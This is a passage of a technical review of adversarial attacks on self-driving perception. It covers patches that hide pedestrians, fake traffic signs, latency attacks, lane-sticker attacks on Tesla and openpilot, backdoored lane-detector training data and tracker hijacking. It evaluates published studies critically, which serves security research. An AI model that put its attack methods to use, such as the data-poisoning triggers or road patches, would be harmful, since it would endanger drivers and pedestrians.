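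Researchers have tested many of the later attacks on the detection of people and vehicles only on digital images, using software to paste the patch onto each object. They usually report the fall in mAP. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measure exaggerates the danger.

In the five-box example, suppose a patch shrinks the second box until it covers only the upper 40% of the pedestrian. Its IoU with the true box is now 0.4, so it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, and average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.38. Yet the detector still finds everyone it found before. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still slow down or stop for such a box, so they count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person.

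Their criterion is better for checking whether the detector has missed a person entirely, but it goes too far in treating partial boxes as harmless. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, a box that covers only 40% of a pedestrian's height makes them seem 2.5 times as far away as they are, so someone 20 metres ahead would appear to be 50 metres ahead.

By the stricter criterion, the team's patches made at least one person vanish in about 55% of images on average across seven driving datasets, compared with 46% for T-SEA, the earlier method they built on. The attack hadn't trained on the detectors used in these tests. The software put a patch on every person in the picture, and one disappearance was enough to count as a success. In a picture of ten people who each independently have a 7% chance of vanishing, at least one vanishes 52% of the time. A single pedestrian with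 a patch on their coat might therefore be much harder to hide than the 55% figure suggests.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues optimised one patch against both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping to find weaknesses that detectors share. On everyday photographs, the patch cut the mAP of SSD, a detector they had not used in the optimisation, to 32%. A plain grey patch, which also covers part of each object, left it at 57%, so the pattern itself accounts for 25 points of the difference. An older patch optimised on YOLOv5 alone lowered it to 37%, so adding the second detector helped only modestly. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and filmed them on vehicles, but they show these results as pictures, without success rates.

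Yan and Hu (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, suggest that earlier patches did poorly on the street partly because they disrupted only some of the detector's decision process, and the rest could compensate. Their attack targets several stages together, and they report higher success rates than earlier methods on several detectors.

### Patterns from image generators

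Older patterns tend to look like coloured noise, which may attract attention, and they often work only on the detector that the attacker used to design them. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to fix both problems with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The attacker adjusts this process so that the image also changes a detector's scores. Because the model was trained on ordinary images, its output tends to look like a logo or street art rather than noise. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists such attacks on YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR.

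Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They printed pictures designed to be mistaken for traffic signs by a detector and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5 misidentified the pictures as signs in 83.3% of frames, averaged over two sign types, three light levels and several angles. The rate for the speed limit sign stayed above 96% even at night, but the rate for the stop sign fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% after dark.

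The fake stop sign also fooled six other detectors in an average of about 90% of frames filmed on a sunny day from straight ahead. It fooled YOLO v4 least often, in 64% of frames overall and only 17% beyond 25 metres. That might be because YOLO v4 is poor at detecting small objects, real or fake.

Ma and colleagues also compared their pattern with the older appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* by pasting both into 1,000 digital scenes. The older pattern fooled YOLO v3, its original target, 98.6% of the time, but fooled each of seven other detectors no more than about 20% of the time. The new one averaged 82.7% across all eight. The digital test probably understates the older pattern's success, since Zhao and colleagues had measured 48% on Faster R-CNN in outdoor video, where Ma's team found 20% in pasted images. The new pattern also did worse against DETR in the digital test, fooling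 it 42% of the time when pasted and 99% when printed.

The claim that people won't notice the patterns has weaker support. When Ma's team showed images to 121 people, only 21% thought the new pattern was a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so most people didn't make the detector's mistake. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. The team then tested cars on sale, where the result depends on much more than the detector.

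Some recent patterns cover only part of the sign. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches that follow a sign's edge and leave the number or arrow in the middle clear, because that is where drivers look. Its tests used four sign recognition networks and included printed signs at several distances and angles.

### Too many boxes

Some attackers only need to delay the detector's output, even if it is correct. At 30 frames a second, the software has about 33 milliseconds per frame. Most of the detector's work takes the same time whatever the picture shows, but non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes longer when more candidates pass the confidence threshold. In the worst case, it compares every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates and about 50 million for 10,000.

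*Daedalus* (2019) introduced an attack on NMS that aimed to bury the real objects in false ones. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) adapted the attack to slow the detector down. They computed a single change that adds phantom boxes to any frame while preserving the real detections, so an operator who watches only accuracy may not notice. According to *Overload* (2023), researchers had overlooked the problem because they usually test on powerful graphics processors, where NMS takes almost no time. The delay can matter on the small computers found in many devices.

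Attackers struggle to make a detector produce thousands of extra candidate boxes without losing the real objects. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. The time per frame rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, enough to miss the deadline, but the detector found only 18% of the real objects. With a weaker version of the attack, the detector found 64% of them but took 24 milliseconds, which met the deadline. Both results came from digital images.

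Gu and colleagues discuss a re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues that casts doubt on the whole approach. The re-test ran four published attacks, including *Daedalus*, *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload*, against 15 YOLO models. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. The models also cap the number of candidates they pass to NMS, at 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. After timing NMS with artificial boxes, Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that no attack could delay it by even a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, an attack could still delay YOLOv5 by two seconds, but YOLOv8 by less than half a second.

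Physical attacks are also limited because a projector or poster affects only part of the view. *SlowPerception* (2024) acknowledges that they can therefore create far fewer phantom boxes than a change to every pixel. The paper still reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds from projected patterns, on a system that also tracks the objects it detects. Another projector attack, DetStorm, reportedly caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile with the re-test, which left DetStorm out because its code wasn't public. None of the 13 slowdown attacks that Gu and colleagues compare had a full test on the road.

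Removing NMS protects the detector from being slowed down, but an attacker can still slow the tracking software that follows it. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, Gu and colleagues attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR with digital changes to driving video. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but they produced more phantom objects, all of which the tracker had to process. When each pixel could change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, detection and one common tracker together took 9% to 47% longer and missed no deadlines. When the limit was 32 levels, the slowest combination of detector and tracker took more than 13 times as long and missed every deadline. Both attacks assume that the attacker can alter the camera's pixels directly, and someone with that access has simpler ways to stop the car from seeing.

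## How does the car find the road and its lanes, and how does that fail?

Boxes suit compact objects such as cars and people, but they describe a road badly. A box around a bend would also include pavement, verge and perhaps a house, and boxes fit kerbs and lane lines poorly because these are long, thin curves. A detector can also miss debris, because it reports only the classes it has learned and may have none for a plank or a shredded tyre. To work out where it can drive, the car needs a label for every part of the image, which segmentation provides.

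### A class for every pixel

Most segmentation networks have two halves. The first, the encoder, works like the start of a detector. It applies filters and shrinks the result in stages, so each value in the final feature maps draws on a large part of the image. That context helps because a small area of plain grey could be road, wall or the side of a lorry. But shrinking also loses detail. If the encoder shrinks a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels by a factor of 32 in each direction, each cell of the final map covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is wider than a distant pedestrian.

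The second half, the decoder, enlarges the maps back to full size, usually using finer maps from the encoder's early stages. It outputs a probability for every class at every pixel, and the software keeps the most probable class. A pixel with probabilities of 0.5 for road and 0.4 for pavement becomes road, and the label map no longer shows how close the choice was. The software also has to choose from a fixed list of classes, so if the list has none for debris, the pixels of a plank get whichever label fits best, which may be road.

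The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over all *N* pixels:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_i(y_i)$$

Here *yᵢ* is the correct class of pixel *i*, and *fᵢ(yᵢ)* is the probability the network assigns to that class. A pixel adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

Small objects have little influence on this average. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 40 metres away is about 43 pixels tall and 13 wide, and covers roughly 500 of the two million pixels in a full-HD frame. A network that labels her as road and gets everything else right still classifies 99.98% of the pixels correctly. For this reason, developers often give rare classes extra weight in the loss.

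The standard test score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), partly corrects for size. For each class, researchers count the pixels that both the network and the human labeller assigned to it, then divide by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. They average the results over the classes, so pedestrians count as much as road. But they normally add up each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing, which gives nearby people far more weight than distant ones. A pedestrian 5 metres away covers 64 times as many pixels as one 40 metres away. Suppose a test set contains one pedestrian at 5 metres and ten at 40, and the network labels the near one perfectly but misses all the others. Its score for pedestrians is still 64/74, or 0.86. With 19 classes, the number in the widely used Cityscapes benchmark, missing ten of the eleven people lowers the mIoU by only 0.007.

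### From labels to lanes and grids

To find the drivable area, software can start with the road pixels directly in front of the car and spread outwards until it reaches a kerb, a vehicle or anything else that isn't road. It then has to convert this region of the image into a region of the ground, which it can do with the same flat-road method used to estimate an object's distance. The method has the same weakness here. For a camera 1.5 metres up with the focal length above, a boundary that is five rows too high puts the end of the clear road at 33 metres instead of 30, or at 75 metres instead of 60.

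Lane lines need a further step, because the car has to follow a curve and can't steer by scattered pixels. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, describe four ways to get one. Segmentation-based detectors label the pixels on each line, and software then fits a curve through them. Row-wise detectors choose the most likely position of the line in each row of the image. Anchor-based detectors start from a set of preset lines and adjust the ones that match. Polynomial-based detectors output the numbers that define the curve directly. In its simplest form, seen from above, that curve is

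$$x(z) = a + bz + cz^2$$

where *x* is the line's sideways position at a distance *z* ahead, *a* its position beside the car, *b* its direction and *c* its bend. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, *c* is 0.001, so the line has moved 1.6 metres sideways by 40 metres ahead. That is nearly half the width of an American highway lane, so even a small error in *c* matters.

Fitting a curve fills the gaps between dashes and behind other vehicles, but a few wrong points far ahead can bend the whole line. These errors can occur without an attacker. Paint wears off, snow covers it, and low sun on wet tarmac hides it in glare. Roadworks may leave two sets of lines, and a sealed crack can look much like a painted stripe.

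Many newer systems merge the camera images into the bird's-eye view described earlier, then label squares of ground as road, lane line or kerb instead of labelling the images themselves. An occupancy grid is a related map that records the probability that each square, or each small cube of space, contains something solid. The object doesn't have to be classified, so the grid can in principle include things the detector has no class for, such as a plank. A grid of cubes can also distinguish a bridge above the road from a lorry on it.

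Software can update the grid with each new frame by multiplying odds. If a cell starts at 50% and three independent measurements each give a 70% chance that it is full, the odds become (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The result is wrong if the measurements share an error. A poster on the road that causes a false detection in one frame will probably cause one in the next, and the grid then assigns a rising probability to an obstacle that isn't there. One attack of this kind, AdvRoad, worked across different camera-based 3D detectors and in physical tests, according to Gupta and Passerone.

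### How far does a patch's damage spread?

Each pixel's label depends on the surrounding image, so a patch such as a poster can change labels beyond its own edges. An attacker needs this because the danger comes from mislabeling nearby road or pedestrians, while it hardly matters whether the car labels the poster itself as a wall or a fence.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of adversarial patches in photographs, in a simulator and on a street. They optimised the patches with full knowledge of each network and left the patch's own pixels out of the loss. They focused the optimisation on pixels the network still labelled correctly, to spread the errors to more pixels instead of making existing errors worse.

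On unaltered Cityscapes photographs, the four networks had mIoU scores between 0.69 and 0.79. Nesti and colleagues then pasted in patches that covered about 9% of the image, with these results:

| Network | Random pattern | Patch optimised for varied positions and sizes | Patch optimised for one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
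| PSPNet | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The patches in the last column did the most damage in photographs but almost none in the simulator. On a simulated billboard 7.5 metres wide, they lowered the mIoU by at most 0.02 compared with a random pattern. Even patches designed for the exact position of each billboard lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.13, across three networks and three places. As with attacks on detectors, the reason is that noise made for one image stops working from another angle or in different light, which *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also notes.

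For the street test, Nesti and colleagues printed a 1 by 2 metre poster and tried it on ICNet. The poster changed the labels of a sizeable area around it but not of more distant parts of the image, and the effect weakened as the camera moved away. They questioned the practical relevance of such attacks. In a follow-up, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) again found that the damage often stays close to the patch.

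Size probably explains some of the gap between the photograph and street results. Through the example camera, a 1-by-2-metre poster covers about 1% of the frame from 10 metres away and about 0.25% from 20 metres, while the smallest pasted patches covered 2%. ICNet had also resisted the pasted patches better than most of the other networks. A larger poster and a weaker network might have given a more worrying result, though a larger poster is harder to put up unnoticed.

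A patch that causes only local errors can still mislead the car if it is in the right place. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a printed patch stuck to a cylinder made a network label the cylinder as a cube, though in simple scenes with no traffic. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) applies the same idea to driving, with a patch that looks like a manhole cover and lies on the road, the surface the car most needs to label. The attack targets both segmentation and depth estimation from a single camera, and it worked in simulated driving.

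The finding that damage stays local may also not hold for newer networks. Gupta and Passerone describe SABER, an attack on bird's-eye-view detectors that places objects near a vehicle instead of on it. The attack made several detectors worse at finding the vehicle, apparently because they relied too much on its surroundings. SABER doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because these detectors find objects and don't label pixels. But networks that combine information from several cameras and distant parts of a scene could let an error spread further than it did in ICNet.

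### Stickers that look like a lane

Lane centring, a level 2 feature, steers the car along the middle of its lane. It relies so directly on lane detection that an attacker may need to fool only that part of the vision system.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road had made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

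Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) explained in *Too Good to Be Safe* how the lab had worked out where to put such stickers. They extracted the camera images and the matching lane output from the computer of a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. Without needing to know how the network worked, they drew marks on the images, checked whether a lane appeared in the output, and used a search program to look for marks that were hard for a person to see but produced a strong false lane. The most effective marks were thin strips, much narrower than real lane lines. They worked best on clean ground, where little else interferes with them, but they also worked in dim light.

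The road test took place at a crossroads, where the real lines stop. With Autopilot steering at about 40 km/h, the car followed the false line 5.1 metres to the left and continued in the oncoming lane. The attack succeeded against the whole driving system of a real car, which is rare in this field.

Jing and colleagues blame an overly sensitive network. A lane detector has to pick up faint lines because real ones wear away, but that sensitivity also lets it accept marks a driver would ignore. They suggest rejecting lines that are too small or bend implausibly. That might help at a crossroads, but a strict rule would also discard some real lines that are worn.

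Their claim that a driver would have no time to react is less secure. They say the swerve takes 0.918 seconds and a driver takes 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react. But to move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds from a straight course, a car would have to accelerate sideways at 12 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres can't manage that, so the swerve must have taken longer. At a brisk but plausible 3 metres per second squared, it would take about 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.3 seconds would already be 2.5 metres off course, which is still dangerous, but an attentive driver would have some chance of limiting the danger.

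Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack changes the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention. It didn't mention any plan to fix the weakness.

### The "Dirty Road" study

Autopilot had to steer where there were no lane lines. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on lane centring on ordinary marked roads, where it is designed to work. The target was openpilot, so the researchers had the full code. The attack used a large road patch, like those that cover cracks, printed with a grey pattern that resembles dirt. The pattern left the real lane lines visible and was always darker than they were.

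Fooling a single frame has almost no effect on lane centring, because Openpilot limits how fast the steering can change. At 72 km/h, one fooled frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to work in frame after frame, and each success changes the next image because the car has moved. When optimising the patch, Sato and colleagues therefore used a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the previous errors would have taken the car by each frame, and redrew the road from there. They optimised the pattern to bend the detected lane curve, because they couldn't directly calculate how changing a pixel would affect the final steering command.

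They tested the patches digitally on 40 real driving clips, half from highways and half from local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane, by moving 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. Depending on how faint the pattern was, 97.5% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. That is less than even the shorter reaction times that Jing and colleagues used. However, leaving the lane by a few centimetres isn't a crash, and a driver who then takes over may well recover.

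The patches always worked at 36 metres long, but at 12 metres they worked in only 66% of cases. White lines painted in the same area worked in 54% of cases at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12. Short false lines like those in the Tesla test therefore seem to have little effect where real lines are present. In a survey, 100 people saw the patches from the driver's view. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack took effect.

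Sato and colleagues also ran three tests closer to real driving, each of which left something out:

- In a closed-loop simulator, openpilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. The patch there was 70 metres long.
- On a paper road at one-twelfth scale, a printed patch made openpilot, through its real camera, call for about 24 degrees of steering to the left, when it should have gone almost straight. This held in 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, roughly an overcast midday and far below direct sun.
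- In a real Toyota Camry at 45 km/h, they fed the false lane output directly into the software, with no patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and in none of ten trials without the attack.

The Camry test also shows why other safety features may not help. The lane departure warning never sounded because it used the same false lane data. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 metres from the boxes. Automatic emergency braking never activated.

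Sato and colleagues did not drive a car over a full-size printed patch because they had no private test track. They also assumed that the attacker had recorded the target road in advance and knew the exact software. When they used a patch made for one version of openpilot's lane detector on two others, the success rate averaged 63%. The simulator ran openpilot 0.6.6, which is now more than six years old, so the figures are poor evidence about current cars. In 2026, Gupta and Passerone still used the study as their example of an attack on lane centring.

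According to the website for *Dirty Road Can Attack*, in August 2020 the team began informing 13 companies that were developing lane centring. Ten replied that they had started to investigate. The website doesn't report any fixes.

### Backdoors in the training data

A road patch has to fool a network that was trained correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the network also learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Car companies often pay outside firms to label their images, and Han and colleagues assume that the attacker is such a firm or someone inside it.

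Han and colleagues used a particular arrangement of two traffic cones as the trigger. It looks natural on a road but didn't appear in the common datasets they checked. In the simpler version of the attack, they added the cones to a few training images and redrew the lane lines in the wrong direction. A network trained on these images learns the normal link between paint and lanes, but also learns to link the cones with a false lane. Because the false link comes from the data, the attacker doesn't need to know which type of lane detector the company will train. They tested the attack on one detector of each of the four types.

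The error is the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. With 20 to 100 altered images out of 3,626, the cones turned the prediction by 18 to 26 degrees on average, depending on the detector. Twenty images, about half a percent of the set, were almost as effective as 100. On images without the cones, the altered networks were as accurate as normal ones, with average errors of 0.5 to 2.7 degrees, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

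A person who checked the labels might notice a lane line that runs the wrong way. The second version of the attack avoids this by exploiting the step that shrinks images before training. Han and colleagues subtly changed a picture so that it looked normal and matched its labels at full size, but became a different road with cones, which no longer matched the labels, when the software shrank it. This version turned the predictions by 21 to 35 degrees. In a road test, a small driverless vehicle using a network attacked this way detected a left turn where the road went right, and ran into roadside trees.

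Fixed cones are a somewhat inflexible trigger because they look different with distance and angle. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) aimed for triggers that still work as the scene changes, using mud-like marks scattered on the road. The attack could make detected lanes disappear, straighten, rotate or shift. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to paint mud or a cone into a tenth of the training pictures, each time at the spot where the lane detector was most sensitive.

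Liao and colleagues also ran their own version of Han's attack, which provides a check on the older results. The table shows the success rates in percent, averaged over the types of lane error. For shifted and rotated lanes, the success rate is the share of lane points that landed where the attacker wanted them. For vanished lanes, it is the share of lanes that disappeared.

| Lane detector | Han's attack, highway | Han's attack, city | Liao's attack, highway | Liao's attack, city |
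|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 89 | 64 | 91 | 76 |
| ADNet | 60 | 63 | 81 | 67 |
| SCNN | 93 | 67 | 94 | 71 |
| RESA | 92 | 69 | 95 | 73 |

Han and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 96% on the same highway images. The new figures are broadly similar for three of the detectors but much lower for ADNet, which the 2022 study didn't test. All four results for Han's attack on city images are below 70%, so the early highway tests probably made backdoors look more dependable than they are. The 2025 attack used far more tampered data, 10% of the training set, and assumed that the attacker knew the type of detector.

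Real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and night, shifted the lane LaneATT detected 57% of the time, compared with 74% in the digital test. The digital test used painted mud instead of cones, so the drop doesn't come only from moving to a real road. Both rates are for single images, and Liao and colleagues didn't let the network steer a car.

Removing a backdoor is hard even when the developer suspects one. Training for 50 more rounds on clean data reduced the attack's success rate only from 74% to 64%. Deleting 400 of the 512 units in the network's last filter layer cut it to 16%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 21%. Liao and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL, a general AI model that can describe pictures, to look for anything odd in 100 tampered images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

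The attacker's main obstacle may be the size of the training set. Twenty altered pictures were enough in a set of 3,626, but 10% of the city dataset is almost 9,000 pictures, and a company with a large fleet can collect millions. Neither study tested whether a handful of altered pictures would plant a backdoor in a set of millions. If the number of altered pictures matters more than their share of the set, one small batch from an outside firm might be enough, but otherwise a single dishonest labeller could do little.

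## How do detections become tracked objects, and what does tracking filter out?

A detector processes each frame separately, so it doesn't measure speed or link a pedestrian in one frame to the same pedestrian in the next. The planner needs both kinds of information, because a pedestrian walking towards the kerb is more of a concern than one standing still. Tracking software adds this information and filters out many of the detector's mistakes. An attack can therefore fool the detector in most frames and still leave the planner's list of objects unchanged.

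### Predict, match, update

Most trackers use a design called tracking by detection. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every known object should be, matches the detector's boxes to those predictions, and corrects each track with its matched box.

The usual tool for predicting and correcting is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It stores an estimate of each object's position and speed, and how uncertain those estimates are. To predict, it normally assumes that the object keeps moving at the same speed. It then combines the prediction with the new measurement:

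$$\hat{x} = x_p + K(z - x_p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

Here *x_p* is the predicted position, *z* the measured one, and *σ_p* and *σ_z* their typical errors. The weight *K*, called the gain, is near 0 if the prediction is much more reliable than the measurement, and near 1 if the reverse is true.

Suppose the filter predicts that the woman is 2.95 metres to the side of the car's path, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The detector's box puts her at 2.75 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The gain is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 2.91 metres. The filter also slightly raises its estimate of her speed, because she is closer to the path than predicted and so has probably been walking faster.

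If the detector misses the person, the filter keeps the predicted position, and its uncertainty grows with each frame. If the prediction's typical error reaches 0.4 metres during the gap, the gain is 0.8, so the filter moves its estimate 80% of the way from the predicted position to the next detected one.

SORT, a basic tracker that many later ones build on, matches new boxes to existing tracks by their overlap. According to *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025), it calculates the intersection over union (IoU) between each new box and the box predicted for each track, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall set of pairs. It can process 260 frames a second. Some later trackers also compare the objects' appearance, which helps when two people cross paths.

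### Starting and dropping a track

Two counts determine how the tracker handles boxes and tracks that have no match. The hit count is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker starts a track. This filters out brief false detections. The miss limit is the number of consecutive frames a track can go without a match before the tracker drops it. This lets the tracker keep real objects that the detector briefly misses. A single match resets the miss count to zero, as the SORT pseudocode in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) shows.

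The settings vary widely. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for the hit count and 2 seconds for the miss limit, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second, but says real systems tend to use smaller numbers. SORT originally had a miss limit of one frame, according to *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023).

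The miss limit greatly affects how easily an attacker can hide an object. If the detector misses the object in a share *p* of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance that it misses the object throughout a given run of *n* frames is *pⁿ*. The table shows this chance for three miss limits, and how far a car travels at 50 km/h before the tracker drops an unmatched track.

| Miss limit | Time | 70% missed | 90% missed | 98% missed | Distance at 50 km/h |
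|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 0.17 s | 17% | 59% | 90% | 2.3 m |
| 20 frames | 0.67 s | 0.08% | 12% | 67% | 9.3 m |
| 60 frames | 2 s | almost 0 | 0.2% | 30% | 28 m |

With a limit of 20 missed frames in a row, an attack that fools the detector in 70% of frames has only about a 7% chance of removing a track within ten seconds. With a limit of 5, the same attack removes the track after about 17 frames on average, or just over half a second.

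These figures apply to objects that the car is already tracking. If a patch is on the object before it first comes into view, the attacker only has to stop a track from starting. A high hit count makes this easier, although it protects against phantoms. With a hit count of 6 and 70% of frames missed, the object has only about a 14% chance of being detected six times in a row, and so getting a track, within ten seconds. With a hit count of 2, which *SimpleTrack* (2021) uses, a track would start after about half a second on average.

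### Misses come in runs

In practice, a detector that misses an object in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mostly on features of the object and its surroundings that last for many frames. A pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge is about as hard to see in the next frame as in this one. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception software, says that position errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but those caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface will recur for as long as the car is in view.

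An adversarial patch also stays on the object from frame to frame. In the drive-by videos of Zhao and colleagues, most patterns had a 100-frame stretch in which the attack succeeded in more than 90% of frames. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 70%, roughly the patterns' overall average, such a stretch would almost never occur.

Suppose the chance of a miss is 97% after a miss but only 7% after a detection. The detector still misses 70% of frames in the long run, but the chance that a given run of 20 frames contains only misses is 0.7 × 0.97¹⁹, or 39%, compared with 0.08% if misses were independent. Most papers on detector attacks report an average success rate over all frames, which is therefore a poor guide to whether the car would lose the object.

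Driving tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gave a similar result. A car followed another vehicle while its perception failed at random. Detecting the vehicle more often prevented more collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect.

A gap in detection can also lead to a collision after the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the software treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had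 a related fault. It discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

### The 98% finding and the false velocity

Jia and colleagues argued in 2020 that testing attacks on detectors alone measured the wrong thing. They wrote that with a miss limit of 60, a hiding attack needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking, and that no published attack came close to that rate.

Later papers often repeat this number, but it was calculated, not measured in an experiment. An attack that fails in one frame out of 60 has a success rate of 59/60, and that one failure would be enough to keep the track alive. With a miss limit of 5, which Jia and colleagues also tested, the same reasoning gives 4/5, or 80%, a rate that some of the attacks on detectors had reached. Their general point holds, but tracking's protection depends heavily on its settings.

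They also found an attack, called tracker hijacking, that exploits the tracker. A patch on the back of a vehicle makes the detector replace the vehicle's real box with a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the prediction enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The Kalman filter then treats the shift as movement and gives the track a false sideways velocity. When the attack stops and the real box returns, the track may have moved too far away to match it.

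A small shift in a false box can be enough to send a track across a lane. If the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3, a false box of the same size can be up to 54% of its width to one side of the tracked box, which is about a metre for a car 1.8 metres wide. At 30 frames a second, a metre in one frame would be a speed of about 30 metres a second. If the filter adds only a tenth of that to the track's sideways speed, the track still drifts across a lane in little more than a second.

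The hijacked track survives until it reaches the miss limit, while the real vehicle has no track until it reaches the hit count. Jia and colleagues describe how an attacker could use this to make a parked car seem to pull out, so that the victim's car brakes for a phantom that lasts up to two seconds. The attacker could also make the vehicle ahead seem to leave the lane. With the recommended settings, that vehicle would be untracked for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres.

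Digital tests of the attack used 20 clips from a public driving dataset, ten for each use, with the detector YOLOv3 and a standard Kalman tracker. An attack succeeded if the real box no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped. This took two to three fooled frames on average. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new measurements, and three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted as long as the miss limit.

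### From video clips to a printed patch

The rate of nearly 100% applies when the patch has already produced the false box in three frames in a row. This is hard because the patch must remove one box and create another of the right size in the right place. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the attack and found that it worked only 24.8% of the time on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. The attack tended to remove the vehicle's box without creating the false one, or to leave the real box in place. The two results are compatible if the tracker is easily misled once the false boxes appear, but the patch rarely gets the detector to produce them.

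Ma and colleagues improved how the attack positions the false box. Their method looks for the most vulnerable place on the vehicle, makes sure that the detector reports the false box, and then adjusts the box's position. An early version, which Ma, Wang and colleagues described in *WIP* in 2023, succeeded in 90% of digital tests on YOLOv3 and 80% on the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software. The 2024 version had an average success rate of 98.1% across four detectors, four trackers and 40 clips, with an average of 2.8 fooled frames per success. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker, because most trackers match boxes in similar ways.

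The team then printed patches, put them on the back of a real car and filmed it with the kind of camera Apollo uses. The attack worked in 77.5% of the 40 videos, including 85% of those filmed on a sunny rooftop and 70% of those filmed in a dim car park. When the car had no patch, the software tracked it normally. This is much stronger evidence than the digital tests, although Apollo's software only processed the recordings and didn't drive a car.

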